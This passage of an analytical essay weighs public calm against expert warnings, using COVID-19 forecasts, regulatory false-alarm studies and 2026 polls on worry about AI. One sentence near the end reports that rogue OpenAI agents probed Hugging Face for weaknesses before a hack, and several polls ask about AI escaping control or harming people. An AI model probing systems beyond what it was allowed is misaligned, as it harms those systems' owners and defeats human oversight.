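In Britain, some government advisers were much more worried than the public. Graham Medley, a senior scientific adviser, later told the public inquiry that it was already clear in February that the health service would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of these concerns (BBC News' *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). The inquiry called February a "lost month". The prime minister did not chair a meeting of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, until 2 March, according to the British Medical Association magazine The Doctor.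 At the end of February, only 12% of Britons thought the virus posed a high threat to them. The public may have assumed that the government would act on any alarming advice it received.

Americans had also relied on officials over Y2K, and it had served them well, but officials could find out more about that risk. In 1999 they could get a power company to test its computers and report the result. They had few tests for the virus in February 2020, so the low case count partly reflected how little testing had been done.

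Americans' worry also came to depend on their political party. Gallup (2020) found that 26% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans were worried about exposure in February. In the March poll, the figures were 73% and 42%. Confidence in the government's response had fallen to 43% among Democrats but was still 85% among Republicans. Some of the gap in worry may reflect where people lived, since the first outbreaks were local. But trust in the president's reassurances probably explains much of it, and that trust depended on people's politics rather than on the virus.

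Investors were also slow to react, although they had money at stake and analysts to advise them. Share prices did not fall sharply until 24 February, more than three weeks after the WHO had declared an emergency. Investors still reacted sooner than the general public. By the end of that week, only 18% of Americans thought the virus posed a high threat to them personally.

American specialists saw the long-term danger better than the immediate one. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys of people who build or interpret models of infectious disease, with about 19 participants each week. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of confirmed cases at the end of the week was on average about half the actual number. Their estimates of all infections, including undetected ones, were worse. For early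 March, they were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than most later estimates. Some of those later estimates suggest that tests had found as few as one infection in a thousand.

Yet in mid-March, when COVID-19 had killed fewer than 100 people in the United States, the same specialists put the chance of more than 100,000 US deaths by the end of the year at 66%, and the chance of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The actual number was about 337,000. Their forecast was a much better guide to the risk than public concern in March, when 22% of Americans saw a high threat to themselves.

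### How experts and the public forecast the pandemic

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared the two groups directly. It surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The lay sample matched the population in age and gender. Everyone forecast four numbers. The outcomes in the table are estimates, except for the official count of British deaths.

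| Forecast | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by the end of 2020 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections by the end of 2020 | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| UK deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| World deaths per 1,000 infections | 10 | 50 | 4.6 |

Experts and the public both expected far too few deaths in Britain, and the public's forecast was only a third lower. But the public's forecast combined two large errors that partly cancelled out. The typical layperson thought the virus was more than three times as deadly as it was in Britain, but expected it to infect only about one twenty-fifth as many people as it did. People can therefore be calm about an epidemic even when they overestimate how deadly the disease is, if they don't expect it to infect many of them.

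The researchers also asked each person to give four ranges, each with what they thought was a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If people had judged their uncertainty well, about three of their four ranges would have contained the right answer. On average, 1.8 of each expert's ranges did, compared with 0.5 for members of the public. For British deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges contained the answer, as did 10% of the public's.

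Poor numeracy explains only part of the difference. Even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test gave a median forecast of 800,000 infections, and only 16% of their ranges for deaths contained the actual number. Age and gender did not explain the experts' advantage either. Recchia and colleagues could check the forecasts against what happened, so their study is better evidence than the ones Rowe and Wright reviewed that experts judge a particular hazard more accurately than the public does.

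The study is a limited test of early calm. It took place two weeks after the lockdown began, when the public was no longer relaxed, and it measured forecasts instead of worry. The experts were volunteers who gave quick answers, so they may not represent the scientists who advised the government. Participants also gave their best guess before their range, which tends to make ranges too narrow. Recchia and colleagues also mention that practised amateurs on the forecasting website Metaculus seem to have beaten infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions.

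Forecasts from March have similar errors. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that both health workers and other people in a British survey that month underestimated the scale and length of the pandemic, though the health workers did somewhat better. A German survey in mid-March asked how many people in Germany would have died of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The actual death toll passed the median forecast 16 days later.

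### Why calm comes too late in an epidemic

The German forecast failed so quickly because an epidemic can grow *exponentially*, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. If the number of infected people doubles every *d* days, the number after *t* days is:

infected after t days = infected now × 2^(t / d)

Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 67 million have a virus, and the number infected doubles every three days. Suppose also that each person has 150 acquaintances and infections are spread evenly.

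| Day | People infected so far | Chance of knowing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 8,000 | 1.8% |
| 15 | 32,000 | 7% |
| 21 | 128,000 | 25% |
| 30 | 1,024,000 | 90% |

Halfway through the month, 93% of people still know nobody with the virus, but two weeks later nearly everyone knows someone who has had it. Pachur found that people commonly judge how often a disease kills by the cases among their acquaintances. This method works for diseases whose numbers change slowly, but in this example it would keep most people calm for the first three weeks, while the number infected grew 128-fold.

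A different virus might also have infected 1,000 people but then die out. On day 0, the chance of knowing nobody with the virus is 99.8% in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1. By day 15 the ratio is about 0.93, which would lower the estimated probability that the virus is the growing one from 50% to 48%. By day 30 the ratio is about 0.1, which would lower that probability from 50% to 9%. Knowing nobody with the virus is then good evidence of safety, but if the virus is the growing one, a million people have already caught it.

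A pollster could detect the difference sooner by asking people whether they knew anyone with the virus. On day 15, 7% would say yes in the growing epidemic and 0.2% in the other, a gap a good poll could detect. Asking about worry probably wouldn't reveal the difference, since a speech or a change of wording can shift worry by seven points. In early 2020, even asking whether people knew someone with the virus would have missed most cases, because so few infected people could get a test.

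Deaths are easier to notice than infections, but they come later. Suppose that 1% of infected people die, three weeks after they catch the virus. Ten deaths today would mean that about 1,000 people had been infected three weeks ago. If infections double every three days, about 128,000 people have been infected by now. A public that becomes alarmed at the first ten deaths is reacting to the epidemic as it was three weeks earlier, when it was much smaller.

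Polls have the same problem. Gallup's March survey took 12 days, and at this rate of growth, almost 13 times as many people would have been infected on the last day as on the first. The last respondents were therefore answering about an epidemic of a very different size than the first respondents were.

Specialists who knew the mathematics also underestimated how fast cases would rise. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey on 16 and 17 March in which 18 modellers forecast the number of confirmed American cases on 29 March. The true count was 139,061, above the highest number that 15 of the 18 had thought possible. A small error in the growth rate soon produces a large error in the forecast. If infections double every four days instead of every three, 1,000 infections grow to 181,000 in 30 days instead of just over a million.

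Time passing without harm was much better evidence about Y2K than about COVID-19. The Y2K fault had a fixed size and a known date, and about a third of the failures were due to appear early, so a quiet 1999 was a test of part of the danger. The first quiet weeks of an epidemic provide very little evidence, because nearly all the cases come later. The growth rate is more useful, and measuring it takes at least two counts made by the same method several days apart. If specialists had measured the growth in February and found that it was slowing, their calm would have been much stronger evidence than the public's.

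Waiting for the public to worry can also do serious harm. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an objection from Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact. The exact number depends on assumptions, such as how far people would have cut their contacts without an order. But when infections double every three days, they multiply by five in a week, so even a much lower estimate would still mean that the delay led to many deaths.

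Americans' calm about a pandemic did not make one likely. In 2003, 37% of Americans told Gallup they were worried about exposure to SARS, an earlier coronavirus that never spread widely in the United States. Almost exactly the same share were worried about exposure to the new coronavirus in February 2020.

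## How often calm and alarm have proved right

About the same share of Americans worried about SARS as about early COVID-19, but two cases can't show how often such calm is justified. Asbestos, the ozone layer and Y2K don't help much either, because people remember them for how they turned out. A chemical that worried one toxicologist in 1955 but left the public calm and never hurt anyone probably isn't in any history book. To learn how reliable calm is, we need to know how often a hazard turns out to be serious when people stayed calm despite warnings (a *missed hazard*). We also need to know how often a hazard turns out to be absent or minor when it caused widespread alarm or regulation (a *false alarm*).

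### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of environmental regulation often say that governments act on groundless fears. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked this in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* by collecting 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. Hansen and Tickner describe the work in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency in 2013.

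They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They judged this from reviews by international bodies where they could, then from national reviews, and otherwise from the scientific literature.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
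| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Nitrites can form carcinogens in the body, but they also prevent botulism. American regulators never banned them, but in 1978 they required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which helps keep the carcinogens from forming.

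The four false alarms were saccharin, swine flu in 1976, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. The blight had destroyed much of the American corn harvest, so in 1971 the US Department of Agriculture arranged for extra planting in case it came back. It came back but did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

Four false alarms out of 88 cases is less than 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. The 88 cases include only alarms that critics complained about, so the figure doesn't measure how often alarms in general prove false. False alarms should be more common among the disputed cases, so finding only four seriously weakens the critics' argument.

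The number four depends heavily on the definition. If all 32 undecided hazards turned out to be harmless, the total would be 36, or 41% of the list. The definition also leaves out alarm that never led to regulation. A 1998 study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. This public false alarm isn't one of the four because no regulator restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner point out that regulators act slowly and usually want strong evidence first. So we would expect regulators to raise fewer false alarms than the public does.

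Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers called some highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For dioxin, he says, they treated the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. A risk can also be real but do less damage than people feared. In 1996 a US government research programme found that acid rain had damaged some very sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but that most forests were not known to have suffered. Someone who had expected forests to die across the country would have been badly wrong, even though acid rain counts as a "real" risk. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some of the cases differently.

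Hansen and colleagues say that false alarms are rare compared with missed hazards, but their study can't show this. Their chapter appeared in the series *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose editors were mainly looking for missed hazards. Only five of the series' 34 case studies describe precautionary action, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*. For the first volume, the editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they thought suitable. Nobody has counted missed hazards the way Hansen and colleagues counted false alarms, so there is no figure to compare with the four false alarms they found.

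### Wildavsky's list

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky looked at many of the same alarms in *But is it true?* (1995) and found the evidence for them weak. The book covers cranberries, DDT, dioxin, toxic waste sites and acid rain, among others. Its chapter on asbestos and Alar, a chemical used on apples, is titled "No runs, no hits, all errors".

Hansen and Tickner attributed seven of their 88 cases to this book, some of them jointly with other critics. They judged five to be real risks: acid rain, DDT, global warming and the contaminated towns of Love Canal and Times Beach. They classed Alar as a trade-off between risks, and a 1959 scare about weedkiller on cranberries as undecided. None of the seven was a false alarm by their definition.

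Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. In his chapter on Love Canal, Wildavsky asks whether there was evidence of harm, while Hansen and Tickner ask whether there is good evidence of no harm. If the studies of a waste site are too small to settle the matter, the alarm looks unsupported by Wildavsky's standard, but under Hansen and Tickner's it is still an open question whether the alarm was right. The two sides may also have different exposures in mind. Asbestos killed many factory workers, but their deaths don't show how much danger it posed to children in schools built with it.

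Global warming shows the danger of deciding too early that an alarm was false, because the evidence for it has become much stronger since 1995. Wildavsky's list, like the 88 cases, consists of scares, so it leaves out cases in which specialists gave a warning and the public stayed calm.

### Swine flu and saccharin

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and blood tests showed it had spread to more than 200 recruits. One member of the government's advisory committee suggested making a vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Other officials feared they could not distribute a stored vaccine in time. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and later said, "I think you ought to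 gamble on the side of caution."

The epidemic never came. Vaccinations began on 1 October, and officials stopped them on 16 December because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease that causes paralysis, seemed more common among vaccinated people. It affected about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of them, compared with fewer than one in a million other people.

Ordinary Americans had been less eager than the officials. In August, Gallup reported that 93% had heard of the programme but only 53% intended to get the vaccine, according to *Starting and Stopping*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). About 40 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, eventually got it.

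The people who skipped the vaccine were right about the epidemic, but this doesn't show that they had judged the virus well. Some were afraid of the vaccine. In October, three elderly people died soon after getting it at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Investigators found no connection, but the share of Americans who intended to be vaccinated drifted down. Vaccination rates also varied for reasons unrelated to the virus. San Antonio vaccinated nearly a third of its adults and Houston only 10%. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that vaccine supplies and the competence and conviction of local health officials explain much of the difference.

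Officials were wrong about the virus, but the decision to vaccinate may still have been reasonable. The programme's budget was about $137 million, while the 1968 influenza pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion and killed about 33,000 people. If the vaccine could have prevented half of such financial losses, a pandemic risk above 7% would have justified the budget, even without putting a value on the lives. This calculation leaves out side effects, and lawsuits later added greatly to the cost. In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision, which Sencer had recommended as director of the Center for Disease Control, but accept that it is open to serious question. There had also been early signs that the virus was mild. When British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four had minor symptoms and the others had none.

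The public resisted the alarm over saccharin. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to ban the sweetener because it seemed to cause bladder cancer in rats. A million people wrote letters of protest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Saccharin's mostly sweet following* (2010). Congress then passed *Public Law 95-203* (1977), which stopped the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months and required warning labels instead. Congress kept renewing the delay, and in 2000 the National Institutes of Health took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens (American Heritage, *1977 25 years ago*). Most scientists now think the way saccharin causes cancer in rats doesn't apply to people.

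In 1997 a scientific board voted 4–3 against taking saccharin off the government's list of suspected carcinogens, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted*. The group, which campaigns on food safety, said the best study in humans had linked the sweetener to bladder cancer.

If the majority view is correct, the letter writers were right, but they would probably have written the same letters if saccharin did cause cancer in people. Nobody yet knew that the rat result might not apply to humans. There had been no such outcry in 1970, when the FDA banned another group of sweeteners, cyclamates, on similar evidence from rats. The historian Carolyn de la Peña attributes the difference to declining trust in government and to the Calorie Control Council, a trade group, neither of which depended on what saccharin does to the human bladder.

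### The adviser who is always calm

Some people conclude from cases like these that most scares come to nothing and staying calm is usually right. In his 2022 essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why someone can follow this rule, hardly ever be wrong, and still be useless as an adviser.

In one of his stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Some of her experts study the lava and occasionally tell her that it looks odd. Others secretly consult a rock marked "The volcano is not erupting". The experts who use the rock are right 99.9% of the time, so successive queens promote them. After five hundred years they are the only experts left, and when the volcano erupts, everyone dies.

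The rock's followers say the same thing before an eruption as in a quiet year. Their reassurance therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of an eruption is still 0.1% after the queen hears it. Alexander worries that someone who hears several experts say this will become 99.999% sure that there will be no eruption, instead of 99.9%. That would be correct only if the experts were about a hundred times less likely to be reassuring before an eruption than in a quiet year.

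Someone who predicts no eruption every year, as the rock does, is hard to catch quickly from their record, because they have a 96% chance of never being wrong in 40 years. Suppose an honest expert gives a warning before 60% of eruptions and in 5% of quiet years. This expert is right only about 95% of the time, and nearly 99% of the warnings are false. But the chance of an eruption, normally 0.1% a year, is 1.2% after a warning and 0.04% without one, so the queen learns something either way.

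In March 1884, Sergeant John Finley began issuing tornado forecasts for 18 regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives the results for 2,803 of his forecasts.

| | Tornado came | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, though a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Unlike that constant forecast, Finley's forecasts gave information about when tornadoes were more likely. Tornadoes came in 28% of the cases where he predicted one and 0.9% of those where he didn't, compared with 1.8% of all cases. His "no tornado" forecast had a likelihood ratio of about 0.46, meaning he gave it about 0.46 times as often when a tornado came as when none did.

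In *Rock is Strong*, a reply to Alexander, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the rock can help someone who doesn't know the base rate. A night guard who thinks every noise has a 50% chance of being a burglar would do well to read a rock that says there are no robbers. Mowshowitz also argues that people who always predict no change do badly once somebody scores their probabilities, but this depends on the scoring method. The *Brier score* squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. Over 1,000 years with one eruption, an expert who always said 0% would have a total penalty of 1, and one who always said 0.1% would do hardly better, at 0.999. A logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0% before an eruption.

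If the public is calm about nearly every hazard, its calm says little about whether a particular hazard is serious. Someone who starts with a low estimate of a risk because most warnings prove unfounded should lower it further in response to public calm only if the public tends to be less calm about serious hazards.

### What a fair count would need

To find out whether public calm is evidence that a risk is small, researchers would have to compare serious and minor hazards, including the ones nobody remembers. They could, for example, follow 200 hazards, each from the time a specialist first publishes a warning about it.

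| | Hazard serious | Hazard minor |
|---|---|---|
| Public calm | 40 | 120 |
| Public alarmed | 20 | 20 |

Of the 200 hazards, 30% are serious, including 25% of those the public is calm about and 50% of those that alarm it. The public is calm about 40 of the 60 serious hazards and 120 of the 140 others. This gives calm a likelihood ratio of about 0.78, so it is weak evidence of safety.

A historian of missed hazards would write about the 40 cases in which calm was wrong, and a critic of needless scares would write about the 20 minor hazards that caused alarm. Hardly anyone would write about the 120 cases in which calm was right. A reader who knew about every case except those would think that calm had been wrong 40 times out of 40.

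The closest thing to a fair count covers only hazards that alarmed people. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews Allan Mazur's book of the same name, which re-examines 31 public controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971. Another researcher, Edward Lawless, had collected the cases by 1977, before the outcome of many was clear, so hindsight had less influence on which ones were chosen. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not. With so few cases, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 41% to 74%.

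Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from government agents or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be valid if they appeared when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of news coverage a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid. If public alarm mostly follows coverage, greater alarm may not be a sign of greater danger among warnings that have already become controversies.

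These verdicts are also uncertain. The review calls the cranberry scare a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner left it undecided. But the main limitation for our purposes is that all 31 cases were public controversies. Mazur's count would so correspond only to the bottom row of the invented table, and calculating the likelihood ratio of calm also requires the top row.

Researchers could fill in both rows by sampling warnings at random from a fixed source, such as every substance that factory inspectors described as harmful in a given decade. The sample would then include forgotten warnings alongside the six lines about asbestos from 1899. Researchers would record how worried the public was at the time, and whether it had heard the warning, before looking up what happened. Other people, who didn't know how the public had reacted, would then judge how serious each hazard had proved. Researchers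 would need to allow enough time for harm to appear, which is at least 40 years for a disease like mesothelioma. They would also have to record any precautions, because a hazard that people fixed in time can look as if it had never been dangerous. They could calculate the ratio twice, counting undecided cases first as serious and then as minor.

No one seems to have counted how often public calm and alarm have proved right. Weather services come close for tornadoes, because they can check every warning within hours. About 75% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). For technical risks, past calm would be the hardest thing to measure, since pollsters rarely ask about risks that few people have heard of, such as an obscure solvent. Newspaper archives would show how much coverage a warning got, but we couldn't infer from a lack of coverage whether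 readers would have been calm if they had known about the risk.

The count would also have to be large. Even with the 200 hazards in the example, the true likelihood ratio could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.94 because of sampling error. Because the count would start from the first specialist warning, it couldn't be used to judge calm before any warning.

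## What polls show about public worry over AI

At least five pollsters asked Americans about AI in September and October 2026. Most respondents were worried, and in two of the polls a majority saw some threat to human survival. Yet when Americans were asked in September to name the country's most important problem, only 1% named computers or technology. How calm the public seems therefore depends on whether pollsters ask about AI directly or let people raise it themselves.

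### When a pollster brings up AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

Because the question includes the words "could potentially", someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 1% might truthfully say they are somewhat concerned. The 73% therefore probably includes many people who don't expect a disaster. The 38% is a better measure of strong worry.

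In a poll for Politico, the British firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online between 13 and 15 September how large they thought the risk was that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk: 17% thought it "almost certain" that this would happen, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

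Other polls asked about AI's dangers more generally. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll taken for The Economist between 18 and 21 September. In October, a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right speed and 8% too slowly (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

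People who say they are worried about AI may have different dangers in mind. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A question about "the risks of AI" does not distinguish his concern from that of someone who expects machines to take over the world.

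As with Y2K, the available answers affected the results. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough already and favoured a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Some people who choose a pause over continued development would probably prefer a slowdown if offered one.

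When asked about policy, large majorities still favored oversight of AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control.

### What people name without a prompt

Gallup regularly asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The question is open-ended, according to the topline results of a July survey (Gallup, 2026), so people answer in their own words and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The category closest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology, drew less than 0.5% in each month from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

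This is weak evidence of a rise. In a typical Gallup sample of about 1,000 people, a change from under 0.5% to 1% could mean that six people gave the answer instead of four. The category had also already reached 1% in two months of early 2024, according to Gallup (2024).

The 73% and the 1% are compatible mainly because most people give only one answer to Gallup's question. In the monthly results for January through July 2024, the answers added up to between 133% and 143%, so the average person named about 1.4 problems. Gallup's figure therefore misses someone who ranks AI as the country's third problem. If one in 38 of the Americans who are very concerned about AI and human survival put AI first, and nobody else did, Gallup would record 1%.

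Answers to this question also mostly follow present conditions, and in the autumn of 2026 Americans had other pressing concerns besides AI. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). Inflation had been Americans' top issue for four years, and the share naming it reached a new high in early October, according to YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026). People in other countries also tend to name present troubles. Gallup put a similar question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries in 2025, and the economy was the most common answer, with a median of 23%, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026).

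Gallup may also miss some worry about AI because of how it categorizes answers. It might classify an answer about robots taking jobs under unemployment, and a complaint about children and their phones under technology.

These explanations work less well for the 17% in the Politico poll who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. Anyone who firmly believed that would normally rank it above the price of groceries. Even if everyone who named technology to Gallup belonged to this group, they would make up only about one in 17 of its members. Some of the others may think the disaster is far off or that nobody can prevent it, but many probably chose a dramatic answer without firmly believing it. Prompted polls therefore seem to exaggerate the strength of people's worry, while Gallup's question does not show how many people are worried.

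The share of Americans who name AI or technology as the most important problem could still rise quickly. In mid-2026, 96 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it to be 11.7% in January 2028 (Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*), more than ten times the share in September 2026.

### Using AI and voting on it

Many people who worry about AI use it anyway, so its popularity is not a sign of calm. Half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI in August 2026, and so did 48% of those who used it every day, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. About half of Britons use AI every week despite concerns about privacy and trust (YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*).

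Americans worried about the ozone layer could switch to roll-on deodorant, but people worried about AI and human survival have no similar precaution. Giving up a chatbot would protect their privacy but would do almost nothing to stop someone else's AI from escaping control. Theusch thought AI might end up like the robots in the *Terminator* films, but added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

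Voting is a more useful measure, since governments can restrict AI. Economic issues hurt President Trump's party in the November 2026 midterm elections, after helping him win in 2024, according to exit polls reported by CBS News (2026). In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% chose inflation (Punchbowl News, *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026).

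Large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their own communities, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans were opposed, including 31% who were strongly opposed. But communities were worried about energy costs and other local effects. People who think AI is safe may still object to a data centre that raises their electricity bill, so this opposition is weak evidence that the public fears AI itself.

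The Associated Press poll found that few Americans thought either major party was better at handling AI, so someone who wanted to vote on AI safety would have struggled to choose between them. Many people could therefore have been worried about AI even in an election where it decided few votes.

### How opinion has changed since 2023

By one measure, concern about AI was already widespread in 2023. That July, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% agreed. But agreeing with such a statement is easy, because respondents give up nothing and don't have to say what the government should give up in exchange. When YouGov asked in the same year whether people were concerned about AI causing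 the end of humanity, only 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives said they were.

Pollsters have repeated several questions. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* breaks down its results by ideology. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) tracks trust in businesses' use of AI.

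| Question | Pollster | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
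| Angry about AI | Rutgers University | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Name computers or technology as the main problem | Gallup | 1% or less (early 2024) | 1% (September 2026) |

Most of these measures show growing unease, but at different times and among different people. The share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell after 2025, but at 27% in 2026 it was still higher than in 2023 or 2024. The fall was steepest among adults under 30, although many young people use AI.

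### What moved opinion

In September 2026, several of the best-known people in the AI industry called for slower development, including Elon Musk, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and OpenAI head Sam Altman. In mid-September, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for weaknesses two months before a major hack. Later that month, YouGov described Americans' concerns about AI as rising quickly.

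Much of the unease predates these warnings. The share of Americans who expected AI to do them more harm than good rose before March 2026 and was two points lower just after the warnings. In May, 71% already thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). A different pollster found 64% in October, so the two figures don't show that this worry had fallen, but they give no sign of a jump either.

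The warnings may have done more to raise fears about human survival. A question about daily life would not measure those fears, because someone can find a chatbot helpful at work and still fear what its successors will do. The clearest test would be to ask the same people the same question about survival shortly before and after the warnings. YouGov's two results are too far apart for this, at three years.

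People could have been alarmed by the warnings even though they distrust the industry. In the Politico poll, about half said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. In a Quinnipiac poll two weeks later, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone can hold both views, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be speaking against its interests. To the 26% who think the warnings are marketing, the warnings serve the company's interests and so are much weaker evidence.

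New capabilities are another plausible cause. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over a billion people now use AI, so many of them can see it improve without reading expert opinion. But both liberals and conservatives had access to better models, and only liberals became more worried about the end of humanity.

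That difference suggests politics played a part. Trump has dismissed warnings that AI could end humanity and has opposed slowing its development. In late 2024, before Trump returned to office, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University. By September 2026, Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call AI's risks very serious. The questions differ, but Democrats seem to have gone from the more trusting party to the more worried one.

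YouGov's figures can't show how much of the change was due to politics. If news about AI raised worry equally in both groups, and politics raised liberals' worry and lowered conservatives' by equal amounts, the news would account for 9 points and politics for 10, since 9 + 10 = 19 and 9 − 10 = −1. If politics affected only conservatives, by cancelling a rise they would otherwise have shared, the news could account for all 19 points among liberals. If politics affected only liberals, the news may have had no effect. The mix of people who call themselves liberal or conservative may also have changed since 2023.

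The size of the party gap depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The shares of Democrats and Republicans who called AI's risks very serious differed by 24 points. The parties seem to disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether it exists. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, commenting on the Annenberg survey, was struck by how little AI divided the parties compared with almost every other issue.

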